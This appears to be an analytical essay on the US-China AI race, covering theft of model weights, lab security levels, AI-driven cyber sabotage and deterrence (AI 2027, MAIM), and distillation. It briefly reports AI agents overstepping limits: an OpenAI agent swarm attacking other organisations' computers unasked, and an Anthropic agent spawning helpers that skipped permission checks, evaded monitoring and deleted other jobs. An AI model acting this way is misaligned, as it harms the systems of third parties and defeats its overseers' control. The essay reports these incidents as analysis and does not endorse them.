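Estimates of China's actual computing power differ. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives the United States 77 per cent of total capacity and China 12 per cent, a ratio of about six to one. Parrack puts the ratio at nine to one, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts it at ten to one. Mahmood cites an estimate that all Chinese organisations combined have a fifth of Google's computing power. But the race is between individual projects, and China could concentrate its chips in one. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues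 that China had enough chips to match the largest American training runs when those used about 100,000, but expects the best models to need millions by 2030. A single Chinese project could therefore come closer to the equal case than the national totals suggest.

Changing the other assumptions mostly helps China. If the hackers keep their access and copy every new model a month after it is finished, the lead stays at about a month however little computing power China has. But if the stolen model can do AI research, both sides will speed up, so a one-month lead could mean a much larger difference in ability than it does now.

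### Slowing down until the laboratories are secure

If China steals each new American model soon after it is finished, faster American research gives both countries more powerful models sooner and does little to lengthen the American lead. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, concludes that until the laboratories can resist a state's hackers, "it makes no sense for America to let its labs push the frontier". The danger is greatest with a model that can automate AI research, because its theft would erase the lead just when the United States most needed extra time to work on safety. As evidence of weak security, Harjas cites a July break-in at OpenAI by the security start-up Hacktron, which took over two employees' accounts.

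Parrack makes a more cautious version of the argument. Parrack uses "pacing" to mean deliberately running frontier research below full speed, for example by limiting the computing power that laboratories spend on it, while people go on using the existing models. This would give the laboratories time to improve their security. Parrack argues that the United States would give up less than it seems, because a lead that China can steal overnight "is functionally illusory" and the more durable American advantage is computing power. Parrack assumes that pacing would make AI safer, and asks only whether the United States would give up too much by doing it.

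The argument is strong if theft is nearly certain but weakens as theft becomes less likely. If China had only a 10 per cent chance of stealing the next model, the United States would probably keep most of what it gained by racing. The argument also depends on the laboratories using the extra time for security. Dean estimated that going from SL3 to SL5 would take about twelve months. If American research ran at half speed for those twelve months and Chinese research at full speed, a six-month American lead would disappear. Parrack answers that American laboratories have enough computing power to match the speed of Chinese research with only part of it, and could use the rest for safety and security.

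The American government has already asked for a narrow slowdown, partly for fear of theft. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (interstice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces an Axios article about mathematical work that might help break encryption. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that they were progressing much faster than expected, and the Trump administration asked them to pause the work. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal it. Axios could not establish whether all the companies complied.

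### Public support on condition of security

Lohn proposes that Congress withhold the help AI companies want until they show that they can keep their technology safe. The companies want energy and water, help with financing, and relief from rules on construction, privacy and copyright. They also complain that China is exploiting American investment. Lohn argues that if the public makes sacrifices for AI, the benefits should not go to China. The proposal does not depend on whether the companies should speed up or slow down.

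A condition like this could give the companies more reason to invest in security. Mahmood points out that they have little reason to spend enough on it, because much of the harm from a theft would fall on the country rather than on them. The condition would also put the cost on companies that can afford it. Lohn mentions a Californian law that covers developers with at least $500 million in revenue, and suggests that CISA might be able to impose mandatory security measures if Congress does not act.

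The effect would depend on which security level counted as an assurance, which Lohn does not specify. A company could probably meet a requirement for SL3 fairly soon. A requirement for SL5 could delay public support for a year or more, and a company that needed the support to build its next data centre would have to slow down. A very rich company could refuse the support and keep racing with weak security, unless Congress or CISA also made the standards mandatory.

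### The case against slowing down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the whole industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). He was less worried about theft than about AI that increasingly builds its own successors, and about a swarm of OpenAI's agents that had attacked other organisations' computers without being asked to. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the laboratories, then coordinating among democracies, then trying to reach agreement with authoritarian countries. He thought coordinated pacing could give developers time for safety work without the United States losing its lead.

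Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, cites a Reuters report that House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make the country lose its competitive edge over China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted laboratories to answer for what they create but also stressed staying ahead. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Donald Trump against Anthropic’s slowdown plan. According to Lee (2026), in *Dark models*, Trump responded to the calls for a slowdown by announcing a new agency named AI Force.

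Their argument has some force. The lead is only months long, and the United States cannot make China slow down. If American laboratories stopped for six months while Chinese ones continued at full speed, a six-month lead would disappear. If the American laboratories worked at half speed instead, the lead would last twelve months. Chinese state media have given little reason to expect restraint in return. Xinhua's *Why U.S. AI giants need to hit the brakes first* (2026) called the idea of a "global timeout" neither fair nor realistic and said that the United States should slow down first. The article makes Amodei's last step look difficult, although it is an opinion piece and not a negotiating position.

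The same people often argue that China keeps up by copying American models, a claim that weakens the case against slowing down. Mahmood, who wants the United States to win the race, thinks the steady gap of a few months reflects how long Chinese companies take to distil each new American model and release their own. If that is right, slower American progress would leave China with less to copy. Suppose half of China's progress depends on American progress. If American laboratories worked at half speed, Chinese ones would slow to 75 per cent of their current speed, and a six-month lead would last 24 months, instead of the twelve it would last if China did not slow down. If Chinese companies make most of their progress themselves, as DeepSeek's discoveries suggest they sometimes can, the lead would last closer to twelve months.

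## Race arguments that start from American or mutual sabotage

A country can also change the lead by damaging its rival's AI project. Two arguments from the spring of 2025 depend on such sabotage but differ on who can carry it out. In the security forecast for AI 2027, American AI becomes so much better at hacking that the United States slows China's project by 40 per cent, while Chinese attacks slow the American project by only 5 per cent. In "Superintelligence Strategy", Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that each country can disable the other's project, and that this threat will keep both from racing to superintelligence.

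### The cyberwar in AI 2027

In Dean's forecast, sabotage begins in 2026 with minor attempts to poison training data with corrupted examples that make the finished model worse. Both governments make sabotage a priority in 2027, especially after China steals a leading American model. At first each side hides its attacks, because a bug that nobody notices can hamper research for weeks or months. Later both sides care less about secrecy, but by then each has AI programs that constantly find and fix bugs.

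In AI 2027, China prepares early, sending all the new AI chips it makes or smuggles to a single giant site from 2026. Dean expects China to start moving its researchers there by early 2027 and to cut the site off from outside networks. The American project is spread over many data centres and takes longer to lock down. China still suffers far more from sabotage, because AI does much of the hacking and the American AI is much better at it.

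Dean measures this advantage with a "hacking horizon". An AI with a horizon of 5 hours succeeds at half of the hacking tasks that would take a team of five top professionals 5 hours. The table shows Dean's estimates.

| Date | Horizon of American AI | Horizon of Chinese AI | American sabotage slows China by | Chinese sabotage slows the US by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 5 hours | 2 hours | 2% | 1% |
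| April 2027 | 24 hours | 10 hours | 3% | 2% |
| August 2027 | 400 hours | 100 hours | 10% | 3% |
| December 2027 | 200,000 hours | 4,000 hours | 40% | 5% |

At 2,000 working hours a year, 200,000 hours is 100 years of work for the five professionals, and 4,000 hours is two years. The American advantage grows from fourfold in August to fiftyfold in December, so nearly all the damage occurs in the last four months of the scenario.

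The early horizons come from Cybench, a test of 40 exercises from capture-the-flag contests. The fastest human teams took between 2 minutes and 25 hours, depending on the exercise. Dean divides these times by five because contest problems always have a solution, while a real attacker may have to try about five approaches before one works. A model that can solve even the 25-hour exercises therefore gets a horizon of 5 hours.

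Once a model solves every exercise, Cybench cannot measure further progress. Dean assumes that from then on, hacking ability grows along with the speed of AI research. The fiftyfold gap therefore comes from an assumed American lead in AI research, not from data about hackers. The argument is partly a loop, in which better AI research produces better AI hackers, whose sabotage widens that lead.

### What a 40 per cent slowdown amounts to

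Dean expresses the speed of research as a multiplier, the number of times faster it goes with AI's help than without. In December 2027 the American multiplier is 1,000 and the Chinese one is 200. Both figures already include the effects of sabotage, so a reader who wants the speeds without it has to work backwards:

speed without sabotage = speed with sabotage ÷ (1 − slowdown)

If neither side had sabotaged the other, China's multiplier would have been 200 ÷ 0.60, or about 333, and the American one 1,000 ÷ 0.95, or about 1,053. American research would therefore have been about 3.2 times as fast as Chinese research. Sabotage raises this to 5 times, which is a substantial gain, but the United States would have had a large advantage without it.

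The sabotage also does not stop China. With a multiplier of 200, a project does almost 17 years of ordinary research in a month. If a certain level of AI is dangerous to the United States, a 40 per cent slowdown means China takes two-thirds longer to reach it. At these speeds, the delay could be only weeks.

Dean's worked example does not match the forecast's table. Dean writes in a footnote that in August 2027 China slowed American research to a multiplier of 25, from what would have been 27.78. That is a slowdown of 10 per cent, but the table gives 3 per cent for Chinese sabotage in that month, which would mean an original multiplier of about 25.8. Ten per cent is the table's figure for American sabotage of China, so Dean may have used the wrong row. The slip does not affect the December figures, though these are still one forecaster's rough estimates.

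### The expert polls

Dean drew partly on two anonymous polls of people at AI security workshops. The first, held in Berkeley in November 2024, received 27 answers. Twenty-one (78 per cent) agreed that a state would most likely steal the weights of a frontier model from an American company before 2030, and two disagreed. Seventeen agreed that no company would reach SL5, the security level meant to stop the strongest states, unless the law required or strongly encouraged it and the government helped. Fifteen doubted that the government could bring a whole frontier project to SL5 in under six months, even with a budget of more than $100 billion.

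The second poll, held on a video call in January 2025, had ten participants and a response rate of 90 per cent, so some questions may have received only nine answers. The participants estimated the chance that a group of 200 top AI researchers would include at least one foreign spy or coerced person, even if the government had chosen the group to avoid this. Their estimates were 51 per cent for an American government project and 32 per cent for a Chinese one.

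These figures imply only a small difference in how easily each side can recruit any one researcher. If each person has the same independent chance p of being compromised, the chance of at least one spy among 200 people is 1 − (1 − p)²⁰⁰. The poll's answers then imply that p is about 0.36 per cent for the American project and 0.19 per cent for the Chinese one. In Dean's forecast, both projects halve the group to 100 people by the end of 2027, which would reduce the chance of at least one spy to about 30 per cent for the American project and 17 per cent for the Chinese one.

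Only one question dealt with how much sabotage could achieve. Participants were asked to suppose that China's AI had a hacking horizon of one day, and to estimate how long the American horizon would have to be for the United States to gain an extra month of lead within three months. Their combined answer was about 23 days. Losing one month in three is a slowdown of 33 per cent, so Dean's 40 per cent for a fiftyfold advantage is roughly in line with it. But the participants compared a day with a few weeks, while Dean applies the ratio to horizons of years. No question covered how much Chinese hackers could slow the American project, so the polls provide no support for the 5 per cent.

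With so few participants, one or two unusual opinions could have changed the results noticeably. People who attend an AI security workshop also probably worry more about theft than most specialists do. The 78 per cent figure is useful evidence that people who had thought about theft considered it likely, but participants were not asked which state would commit it.

### How the forecast has done so far

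American models have beaten the part of Dean's forecast that can already be checked. Dean expected the best American model to solve 80 per cent of Cybench by December 2025 and all of it by December 2026. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had solved every exercise in all ten of its trials, though the company used only 35 of the 40 exercises and considered the test too easy to be very informative about its best models. It gave Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a score of 89 per cent. Dean's forecast allowed a model ten attempts at each exercise, while Anthropic scored single attempts, so the models beat the forecast by more than the difference in percentages.

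In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a House subcommittee that the newest models' hacking skills followed a trend that had been visible for nearly two years. Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers.

Publicly released Chinese models did slightly worse than Dean expected. Dean forecast that the best Chinese model would score 50 per cent on Cybench by December 2025 and 90 per cent a year later. Around the end of 2025, CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, measured 40 per cent for both Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V3.1, against 73.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5. A Chinese company could have had a better model that it had not released, and giving the models ten attempts would have raised their scores, so the forecast was only slightly too high, if at all.

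American models also did much better on harder tests in 2026. On a set of difficult capture-the-flag exercises run by CAISI (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 32 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 71 per cent. CAISI estimated that the Chinese model was about eight months behind in overall ability. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared another Chinese model with the best American ones at turning known browser flaws into working attacks. Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, while the leading American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

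An eight-month lag implies a gap much smaller than fiftyfold. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated in February 2026 that the length of the hacking tasks AI could handle was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, an eight-month lead corresponds to a factor of 2^(8 ÷ 4.7), or about 3.3. Dean's figures for December 2026 give the American AI a similar advantage, a factor of 2.5. A factor of 50 would require a lead of about 26 months. This is only a rough comparison, because the institute's measure differs from Dean's and the newest American models have exceeded the institute's trend.

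In the forecast, the gap grows to fiftyfold without a two-year lead because AI research speeds up enormously during 2027. But AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. If that continued, the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. The United States has the better AI hackers, as Dean predicted, but not yet the overwhelming advantage that makes the sabotage in the forecast so one-sided.

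### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when they published "Superintelligence Strategy" in March 2025. They call their idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the theory that nuclear powers avoid war because each could destroy the other even after being attacked. Their argument has four steps:

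1. A state that alone controlled a superintelligence could dominate every other state, and one that built it and lost control of it could endanger them all.
2. Other states would therefore rather sabotage such a project than let it finish.
3. They are able to do so, by secretly degrading its training runs or, if that fails, by physically damaging its data centres.
4. Because every government knows this, none will dare to race for sole control.

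The third step does not require either country to be the better hacker. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend it by arguing that AI projects are vulnerable. A frontier project needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. Most laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could delay the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take a great deal of time and money that a company would prefer to spend on research.

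The paper combines a prediction that states will behave this way with advice on making the arrangement more stable. Delaney, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, estimates how likely the prediction is to come true in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. Delaney gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks would in that case delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying the three gives about 25 per cent.

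Better information about Chinese hackers would mostly affect the second of these numbers. Even if everyone were certain that China could and would delay American AI by six months, the result would rise only to 42 per cent (0.7 × 1 × 0.6). The other two numbers depend on what the two governments believe about superintelligence and how much risk they will accept. The third would probably also rise if Chinese sabotage were known to be very effective, so 42 per cent is not a strict upper limit.

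### Whether the comparison with nuclear weapons holds

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that one country would get far enough ahead to dominate the others. China has stayed about six months behind the United States for years, and it could steal a superintelligence instead of building one. They also expect nuclear weapons to keep deterring a country with better AI.

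Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a gap of a few months could suddenly become enormous once AI does all the research by itself, a process they call an "intelligence recursion". An online reply to Wildeford and Delaney's article argues that stealing the weights could count as sabotage, because it shrinks the leader's advantage. Theft is an odd thing to call sabotage, since the victim's project keeps running, but it could let a country respond to a dangerous American lead without disabling anything.

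Wildeford and Delaney mainly object that AI projects lack the features that made nuclear deterrence work. A missile launch is unmistakable, the victim knows who fired, and enough of its own missiles would survive to hit back. AI progress is gradual, so a country can approach superintelligence without ever doing one thing that obviously justifies an attack. A cyberattack may also be impossible to trace, and may fail.

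This objection is partly wrong. In MAIM, a state attacks a project before it is finished instead of retaliating for an attack on itself, so it does not need forces that can survive a first strike. The saboteur also does not have to be identified, because a government that expects its project to be sabotaged has a reason not to start it.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose a fairly specific limit for when to attack: a large fleet of AIs that designs the next generation of AI without human help. They also argue that a limit can deter without being exact. For example, American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no country seems to want to test how destructive it would have to be.

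David Abecassis argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that such a limit may come too late, because a country that waits until a rival has fully automated its research has very little time to detect this and respond. MIRI would prefer much earlier limits, on making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres, because these activities are easier to monitor. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have the step from automated research to superintelligence taking months or years. They concede that it could be faster, in which case states would need an earlier limit.

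### Whether sabotage would stop a project or only delay it

Another worry is that sabotage would fail, which the reply about retaliation does not address. Abecassis expects sabotage to cause delays. Developers monitor training runs closely and can return to an earlier saved copy if someone corrupts one. A program that destroys hardware would have to work on different kinds of machines with different owners, and staff could switch off the power once they noticed it. Even Stuxnet, by MIRI's account, probably hit only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached.

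Abecassis has also seen war games on this question, including one based on AI 2027. Players for the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects covertly, and both projects continued more slowly. Abecassis had not yet seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even military strikes stopped AI development. This is weak evidence about real attacks, because the sample is small and a game's result depends on what its designers and players assume about sabotage. It does suggest that people who think hard about the problem tend to expect sabotage to delay AI development rather than stop it.

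A delay may not be enough to deter anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja quote a RAND analysis by Iskander Rehman and colleagues, who point out that a country that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. The country might therefore just as well try. Suppose that success is worth V to a government, the attempt costs C, and sabotage has a chance s of stopping it. Racing is then worthwhile on average if

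(1 − s) × V > C

If success is worth ten times the cost, sabotage has to work more than 90 per cent of the time before racing becomes a bad bet, and if it is worth a hundred times the cost, more than 99 per cent. The first step of the MAIM argument is that the prize is world domination, which makes the value of success enormous. The premise that gives states a reason to sabotage therefore also makes sabotage less likely to deter racing.

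But Abecassis accepts that cautious leaders might hold back from a project that would probably fail, no matter how large the prize. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the threat of sabotage is useful even against a country that races anyway, because that country would have to spend money on protection instead of research. This is plausible, but it is a more modest claim than the original, since it makes MAIM a way of slowing a race, much like the sabotage in Dean's forecast.

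The critics also fear that sabotage could escalate into a war between nuclear powers, though Hendrycks and Khoja blame that danger on the race itself.

### Whether each side could see what the other was doing

A saboteur needs to know when a rival project has become dangerous. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that the United States and China could easily misjudge this. Chips and data centres are the easiest to count, but a better algorithm can matter as much. For example, American officials from two administrations said that DeepSeek's R1 model had surprised them. Spies also have many laboratories to watch, and a breakthrough might happen faster than they can report it.

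Mistakes in either direction would be serious. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud computing service and sabotage a project that did not exist. It might also not notice a new kind of model until China had used it to get far ahead.

Arnold thinks that China can spy on American laboratories more easily than the United States can spy on Chinese ones, because American security is lax and Chinese companies work closely with a government that watches its own citizens. Chinese companies publish many of their models, which helps American analysts, but a published model reveals little about what its maker is training next. If Arnold is right, the United States could have excellent tools for sabotage and still not know when to use them.

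Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor information makes conflict more likely, but they say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. This is a fair answer to the charge that their proposals create the danger, but it does not show that the proposals would work. They hope that inspections and checks on chip locations will eventually supplement spying. MIRI's paper argues that this plan is circular, because a state would use the threat of sabotage to win inspections but would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja could reply that ordinary spying is good enough to begin with, at least while the laboratories remain so insecure.

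### Superiority, parity and the rankings

Dean's forecast depends on American superiority, whereas MAIM requires each side to be able to stop the other's project through sabotage, even if one is more skilled. The forecast's numbers would not support MAIM at any point. In April 2027 the two sides are nearly even, but they slow each other by only 2 or 3 per cent, which would hardly deter either. By December the United States can seriously damage China's project but has little to fear in return.

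Supporters of MAIM could answer that Dean counts only cyberattacks. Delaney's list of possible Chinese sabotage methods includes missiles and hiring American criminals to cut a data centre's fibre-optic cables or damage its power supply. With such methods, a country could disable its rival's project even if its hackers were much worse.

As with the arguments about theft, national rankings of cyber power cannot settle either of these arguments. Dean's forecast depends on which country has the better AI, and MAIM depends on how vulnerable a few facilities are to sabotage.

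China's skill at theft is even an argument against MAIM. Delaney points out that if China could keep stealing American model weights, it might never fall far enough behind to need sabotage. It would still have less computing power to run the stolen models, so theft might not reassure it for long. Even so, it is hard to argue both that China can steal whatever it likes and that it will be driven to sabotage.

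The two arguments also lead to opposite advice about security. Delaney suggests that someone who prefers an American victory should strengthen data centres and prepare to spread training over many sites. Someone who prefers MAIM should build data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and should not aim for SL5, because attacks have to remain possible. Hendrycks and Khoja warn only against hardening that a rival might find threatening. But if Chinese saboteurs can get into a laboratory, Chinese thieves probably can too, so preserving MAIM could mean accepting the theft that Aschenbrenner and the Harrises want to prevent.

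## Whether China can steal frontier AI, and what it has taken

An employee can leave an American laboratory with its documents, a rival company can train a model on an American model's answers (distillation), and hackers can break in and copy a model's weights. The public evidence for these routes is very uneven. An American jury has convicted a Google engineer of taking documents, and American companies and agencies have made detailed accusations of distillation, but nobody has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights.

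### How well the laboratories are defended

The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that two people familiar with security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic put both companies "at or just below" SL3 on RAND's scale (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). SL3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates. Even at SL3, both companies would be one level below what they need to stop a routine Chinese operation.

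Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at SL3. Some retellings have shortened "at or below" SL3 to "below". The summary above *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) does this, although the article itself has the full phrase.

Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. This is a fair objection to a precise rating, because an outsider can learn a lot from former employees and published policies but cannot test whether a server that holds weights actually blocks their transfer. The rating could be too low or too high, since an outsider might miss a good control or believe in one that does not work. Reuters could not verify the newspaper's account, and neither company immediately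 answered its questions.

The objection matters less than it might, because Anthropic doesn't claim to be safe from China. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it aimed to protect the weights of its stronger models from most criminals, activists and corporate spies. It excluded state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten other groups with state-level resources, and "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic defines these insiders by access instead of skill, so the term covers anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The company therefore doesn't promise to stop even an engineer of ordinary skill who works on those systems, who is the kind of person a spy agency would most like to recruit.

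The company listed ten controls on the weights. A second employee has to approve each request for access. Limits on outgoing traffic make moving several terabytes slow and conspicuous. Servers reject sensitive commands from outside approved network locations, even if the sender has a valid password. That last control would have hindered a method Volt Typhoon favoured, stealing an administrator's password and using it to get back in. It would not stop an intruder who had already taken over an approved machine.

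Anthropic's second risk report, published in August, was no more optimistic about defending against states. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the 186-page document, relays the company's view that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, can yet stop state hackers who use zero-day attacks. Anthropic also redacted caveats on six of the ten controls it lists without saying which, so outsiders cannot judge how well the controls work in practice.

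One incident in the August report suggests that a careful intruder might go unnoticed. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent launched helper agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and Anthropic's automated monitoring covered none of them. People noticed only because one helper deleted a large number of other jobs, which a thief would take care to avoid. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the incident, but its monitoring still does not cover all use of sensitive clusters.

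Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide push to improve security that began in early April, when the company's security team decided that its new model, Mythos, was good enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It cut the number of people and programs with standing access to weights, and set its clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. Most teams had met their targets by early summer. The August report came after this work and still put state hackers out of scope, so several months of unusual effort did not close the gap.

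Rosen told the Financial Times that to improve security further, the companies would have to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict what employees can see, all of which could slow research. Edouard Harris told Perrigo that dozens of data-centre sites might be impossible to retrofit to the necessary standard. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks that the laboratories could do much more and that the government should require it.

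All this makes theft by China feasible, but it doesn't show how likely theft is to succeed. That also depends on how many of China's best hackers are working on the problem, and SL3 describes only the defence.

### The Google engineer

A Google engineer committed the best-proven theft of American AI secrets without hacking. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, who had copied secrets into a notes application while working at the company, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Ding had taken thousands of pages about the chips, networking and software Google uses to run large AI models in its data centres. While still at Google, Ding discussed a senior job with one Chinese start-up and founded another.

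The charges concerned stolen information about infrastructure, not a model's weights. That information would be useful to a company trying to make thousands of chips work together, a hard problem for Chinese developers who cannot simply buy the best American systems. The verdict established that the theft occurred but did not establish how much any Chinese project gained from it.

It also did not establish that Beijing ordered the theft. Under American law, stealing a trade secret is economic espionage if the thief intends or knows that it will benefit a foreign government or a body that the government controls. Prosecutors relied partly on Ding's application to a talent programme in Shanghai, in which he wrote of helping China to reach the international level in computing infrastructure. He seems more likely to have been hoping for a reward from the state than acting on its instructions.

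Prosecutors say Google noticed only in December 2023, about nineteen months after the first uploads. Several of Anthropic's controls would do little against a theft like this. A limit on outgoing traffic catches transfers of terabytes but would miss a few thousand pages of text, which take up a few megabytes. Two-person approval protects the weights but not a design document that hundreds of engineers need to read.

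An employee can also move to China and bring what they know about training models without stealing any files, and perhaps without breaking any law. Lohn describes China's use of inducements, such as the Thousand Talents recruitment programme, and coercion, through the Operation Fox Hunt campaign. Lohn adds that American policies that drove foreign researchers away have helped China recruit.

### Distillation

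On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory that accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means putting huge numbers of questions to American models and training their own models on the answers. American developers do not offer their services in China, so this is usually done through resellers or accounts under false names. Distillation uses the answers any customer would get and does not involve copying the model's weights.

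Anthropic has published the most specific numbers. In February 2026 it attributed about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It has since attributed 151 million to Alibaba, about nine times as many as the other three together.

The number of exchanges is a rough guide to what a company learned. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that it had used about 800,000 examples written by its own R1 model to teach much smaller models to reason step by step. A similar exercise would need far fewer than 151 million exchanges, and even the number attributed to DeepSeek is not trivial. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic treats roughly 10,000 transcripts as enough for a successful attack, provided training on them improves a model at risky tasks such as hacking.

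Ordinary use can also produce very large counts. If 10,000 engineers at a big company each had 100 exchanges with an American coding assistant per working day, they would reach 151 million exchanges in about 151 working days without distilling anything. Anthropic therefore has to distinguish distillation from ordinary use by other signs, such as linked accounts and repetitive requests aimed at one skill. It can see these in its records, but outsiders mostly cannot. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the accusation, though Lohn points out that OpenAI and Google's parent company have made the same complaint.

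Reuters reported in November 2026 that Chinese officials had used talks in July to defend distillation as a standard technique. Developers everywhere do use it to make small, cheap models out of their own large ones, but using it on a competitor's model, under a false name and against the competitor's terms, is contentious. Lohn could not say whether that breaks American law, because it is uncertain whether the statutes on computer fraud, copyright and economic espionage apply. Lohn also doubted that a bill introduced in the Senate in April was strong enough to settle the matter.

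Sources disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The steady lag of about half a year fits either account. Mahmood attributes the lag to the time distillation takes, but it could also result from Chinese companies doing their own research with fewer chips.

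Anthropic trained basic models on transcripts of its commercial models' work and tested what they had learned. It first used ordinary transcripts, then ones it had altered to be less instructive. The alterations clearly reduced the gains in coding and hacking, while the results in biology were mixed. The ordinary transcripts therefore passed on useful skill. But Chinese models that are already well trained would gain less from them than basic models would, so the experiment does not measure how much China depends on such transcripts.

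Anthropic's defences now include the alterations. Customers see a summary of its models' reasoning instead of the full text, so a copier gets the answer but not the detailed steps behind it. On Claude Fable 5, a smaller model also paraphrases what the main model writes between steps of a long task. Anthropic concedes that the defences are "not yet highly robust" against someone determined to get round them. Lohn mentions that code that leaked from Anthropic this spring contained a more aggressive measure, a routine for poisoning models built to copy its product.

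These defences could eventually help settle the argument about what explains China's progress. If distillation is the main cause and the defences work, Chinese models should fall further behind the American models that have them. If the lag stays at half a year, either the defences have failed or Chinese companies never depended on distillation as much as the US government thinks. A chip shortage could also widen the gap, so a longer lag would not by itself show that distillation was the main cause.

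### Break-ins and model weights

As of early December 2026, no government or company has publicly confirmed that a state's hackers stole the weights of a frontier American model. The Harrises judge that China has "almost certainly" gained access to every laboratory, but they name no stolen model. Most participants in one of the polls Dean used expected such a theft before 2030.

In early 2023, a hacker broke into a forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work. Executives told the staff that April but did not tell the public. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024.

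In July 2026 the start-up Hacktron broke into OpenAI as part of a bug-hunting programme, according to Rao (2026) in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that three researchers from the small Indian firm used Anthropic's Claude. An attack with so few people and so little money is close to the bottom of RAND's scale, so its success is embarrassing for a company supposedly near SL3. But the researchers took over employees' accounts, and a laboratory can protect its weights much better than its accounts.

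Outsiders have also used a restricted model without permission. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get an access key for its models. The key let them use Mythos Preview for about two weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that nobody took weights or entered the company's core networks, and that Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip. Someone with such a key can query the model only until the company cancels the key, whereas stolen weights would keep working.

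The lack of a confirmed theft is reassuring only if a theft would probably have become public. Let p be the probability that a theft happened, as estimated before considering the silence, and d the chance that the public would know by now if it had. After the silence, the probability is

p × (1 − d) ÷ [p × (1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that a theft has happened, and that the public would hear of one theft in ten. If no theft has been reported, they should still put the chance at 47 per cent. If the public would hear of eight in ten, the chance drops to 17 per cent.

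The low value of d seems closer to the truth. The victim has to notice the theft and then admit it, and a company that hopes to raise billions of dollars has a strong reason to keep quiet. American spies who learned of the theft from a source in China would keep it secret to protect the source. The experts RAND interviewed said that most of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and OpenAI's much smaller breach took more than a year to become public.

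A thief could also hide the stolen model fairly easily. If a Chinese company offered it to the public, Anthropic or OpenAI might recognise the way it answered. But a model distilled from millions of Claude's answers would also sound like Claude, which would make a stolen one harder to identify. If a spy agency used the model only on its own computers, the American companies would not see its answers.

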